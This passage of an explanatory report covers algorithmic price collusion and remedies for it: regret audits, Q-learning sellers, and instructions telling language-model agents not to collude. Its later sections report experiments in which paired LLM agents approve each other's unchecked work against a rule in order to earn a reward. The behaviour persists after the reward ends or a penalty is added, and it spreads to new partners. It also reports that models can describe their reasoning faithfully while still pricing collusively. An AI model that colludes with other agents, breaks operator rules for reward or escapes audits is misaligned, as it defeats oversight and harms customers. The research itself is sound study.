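Sellers that keep the price at 1.925 by threatening a price war have regret of 0.074 each, so any threshold below that would catch them. They could object that they cannot earn the extra 0.074, because the rival would retaliate. Hartline and colleagues answer that prices which depend on such threats are what they mean by collusion. American courts have been reluctant to go that far. In a 1988 opinion that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could make a firm ignore how its rivals would probably respond to its prices, which is in effect what the audit would require.

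Sellers that charge 1.925 because neither has tested lower prices have the same regret and also fail. So do the sellers that misjudge demand because they ignore the rival. At a price of 1 in the linear market described earlier, each could earn 0.563 instead of 0.500. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail without colluding, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has no good business reason to use software that optimises badly, since better programs are easily available. In the last row, the audit also flags sellers that charge barely more than cost, which harms only the sellers themselves.

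Sellers that compete pass the regulator's test only if their records contain evidence that they compete. Suppose a seller charges 1.473 in every round and the next lower price it could charge is 1.43. It has no sales data at 1.43, so the regulator assumes that all customers would have bought at that price, for a profit of 0.43. The seller fails even though it is already doing as well as it can. To pass, it has to try other prices occasionally.

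The learner would pass the audit if it has no swap regret, but the optimiser would fail. In the worked example, the optimiser earns 0.368 per round and could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner did. Hartline and colleagues make the same point about the theorem, and add that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level. This is a strong argument for auditing every seller in a market, not only the one that looks suspicious.

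The audit's weak point is that the regulator usually knows only a range for a seller's costs, and a seller passes if any cost in that range would justify its prices. Hartline and colleagues tested this on two Q-learning sellers without memory, which ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65 in most of 100 runs, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006, so it failed. But if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The experiment also shows that the audit can catch high prices that don't depend on threats, since sellers without memory could not have punished each other.

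The refined test also needs a lot of data to guarantee its result. Its formula gives about 1.6 trillion rounds for 15 prices up to 1.97, a regret threshold of 0.01, 95 percent confidence and every price charged at least 1 percent of the time. That figure covers the worst case, and a million rounds were enough for useful estimates in the simulation. Hartline and colleagues still consider the test best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

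Lawmakers would have to require the audit, because a firm that profits from high prices won't volunteer for it. Firms could comply by using learning rules that reach competitive prices on their own, such as those Bichler and colleagues tested. Hartline and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chassang and Ortner (2023) that would require each firm to run its pricing program inside a second program that keeps regret low.

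### Telling agents not to collude

A firm that uses language models has a much easier option, which is to instruct them not to collude. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions of this kind. Such an instruction can change whether a model tries to collude, but it does not specify the competitive price. A model that tends to overcharge even without trying to collude may follow the instruction and still overcharge.

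Evidence from another market suggests that such instructions are unreliable. *Institutional AI* studied language-model firms that chose quantities instead of prices. Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that a rule against collusion did not work reliably there when it was only in the prompt, but worked when something outside the agents enforced it.

The firm that deploys the agent writes its instructions, so this works only if the firm wants the lower price. A regulator could require the wording but would find it hard to check that the agent obeys it. Reading the agent's reasoning is not enough. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that models can describe their reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level.

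### When the incentive has gone

All these remedies assume that agents will change their behaviour when the incentive or the rules change. Cahyono tested this assumption in October 2026, on a task that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed. In this task, "collusion" means that two agents approve each other's work against the rules, and no prices are involved.

In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, two agents each check a small computer program for errors. They then exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters and decide whether to accept each other's work. They may accept only after seeing the other's complete log, but the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit in the messages, so following the rule means rejecting everything. However, the agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the actual quality of the work, and accepting usually earns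 those points. Across ten models, the agents drifted into accepting each other's work in 94 percent of runs.

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had accepted each other's work twice, then saved their complete history and restarted play from it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

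| Change after the behaviour had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

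Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work, so the reward started the behaviour but was not needed to keep it going. The penalty result is weaker than it looks because, if a wrong verdict earns nothing, a 10-point penalty only cancels the reward for accepting good work and leaves accepting no worse than rejecting. A 30-point penalty would have tested deterrence better.

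Replacing one agent did not stop the other from accepting. After the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, although its new partner never did. While the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Even when the newcomer was a different model, mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs. The high prices of Q-learning sellers, by contrast, collapsed as soon as the sellers met an unfamiliar partner.

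Deleting only part of the agents' memory usually did not stop mutual acceptance, which continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped when it lost the record of its past messages.

Removing the original cause, a limit on messages, worked at once. Cahyono told the agents that the limit no longer applied and planted errors in one agent's work. Pairs that had been approving work without checking it now read the logs, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models.

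Much of this has a more innocent explanation. The agents had been rewarded for accepting summaries under a rule that nobody could follow, so they may reasonably have concluded that the operator wanted summaries. Hearing that the reward had stopped gave them no reason to revise that view. Cahyono also thinks it was a reasonable adaptation for the agents to accept summaries at first, but not to keep accepting them.

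We do not know whether high prices would persist in the same way. Cahyono tried a pricing game and an auction with GPT-6-Luna, but new agents did not start out competitive in either, so the results could not distinguish persistence from ordinary behaviour. Until someone finds a suitable test, a firm or regulator that changes an agent's instructions would be wise to clear the agent's whole memory too.

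### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works against threats of punishment may not lower prices that are high for other reasons. Hiding rivals' prices, for example, makes it harder to notice and punish a price cut. But it would not help with two sellers that have no memory and are stuck at 1.925 because neither tests lower prices, since they never use the rival's price. Hiding prices could be harmful when sellers misjudge demand, because they need the rival's price to correct the mistake.

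| Why the price is high | Likely to help | Likely to do little |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of a price war | Guaranteed display for a seller that cuts its price; a regret audit | More testing of prices |
| Neither seller tests lower prices | Continued random testing; a regret audit | Hiding rivals' prices |
| Demand estimates ignore the rival | Including the rival's price; independent testing | Hiding rivals' prices |
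| An optimiser leads a learner | Auditing both sellers | Improving the learner's estimates |
| A language model's pricing habit | A different model; training in the market | An instruction not to collude |

More testing helps sellers that do not know undercutting raises profit, but sellers that fear a price war may already know this. Steering can help both kinds in different ways. When the platform shows both sellers, cutting the price from 1.925 to 1.473 raises a seller's profit by 9 percent in the next round. When it shows only the cheaper one, the same cut raises expected profit by 59 percent. A seller that still experiments should notice this larger gain much sooner, but one that has stopped experimenting will not notice it.

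The audit measures only what a seller could gain by changing its price, so it does not depend on the cause. This is useful in markets such as German petrol, where nobody outside the firms knows what the programs have learned. The public records there contain every station's prices but not its sales, so a regulator would first have to obtain the sales figures from the stations.
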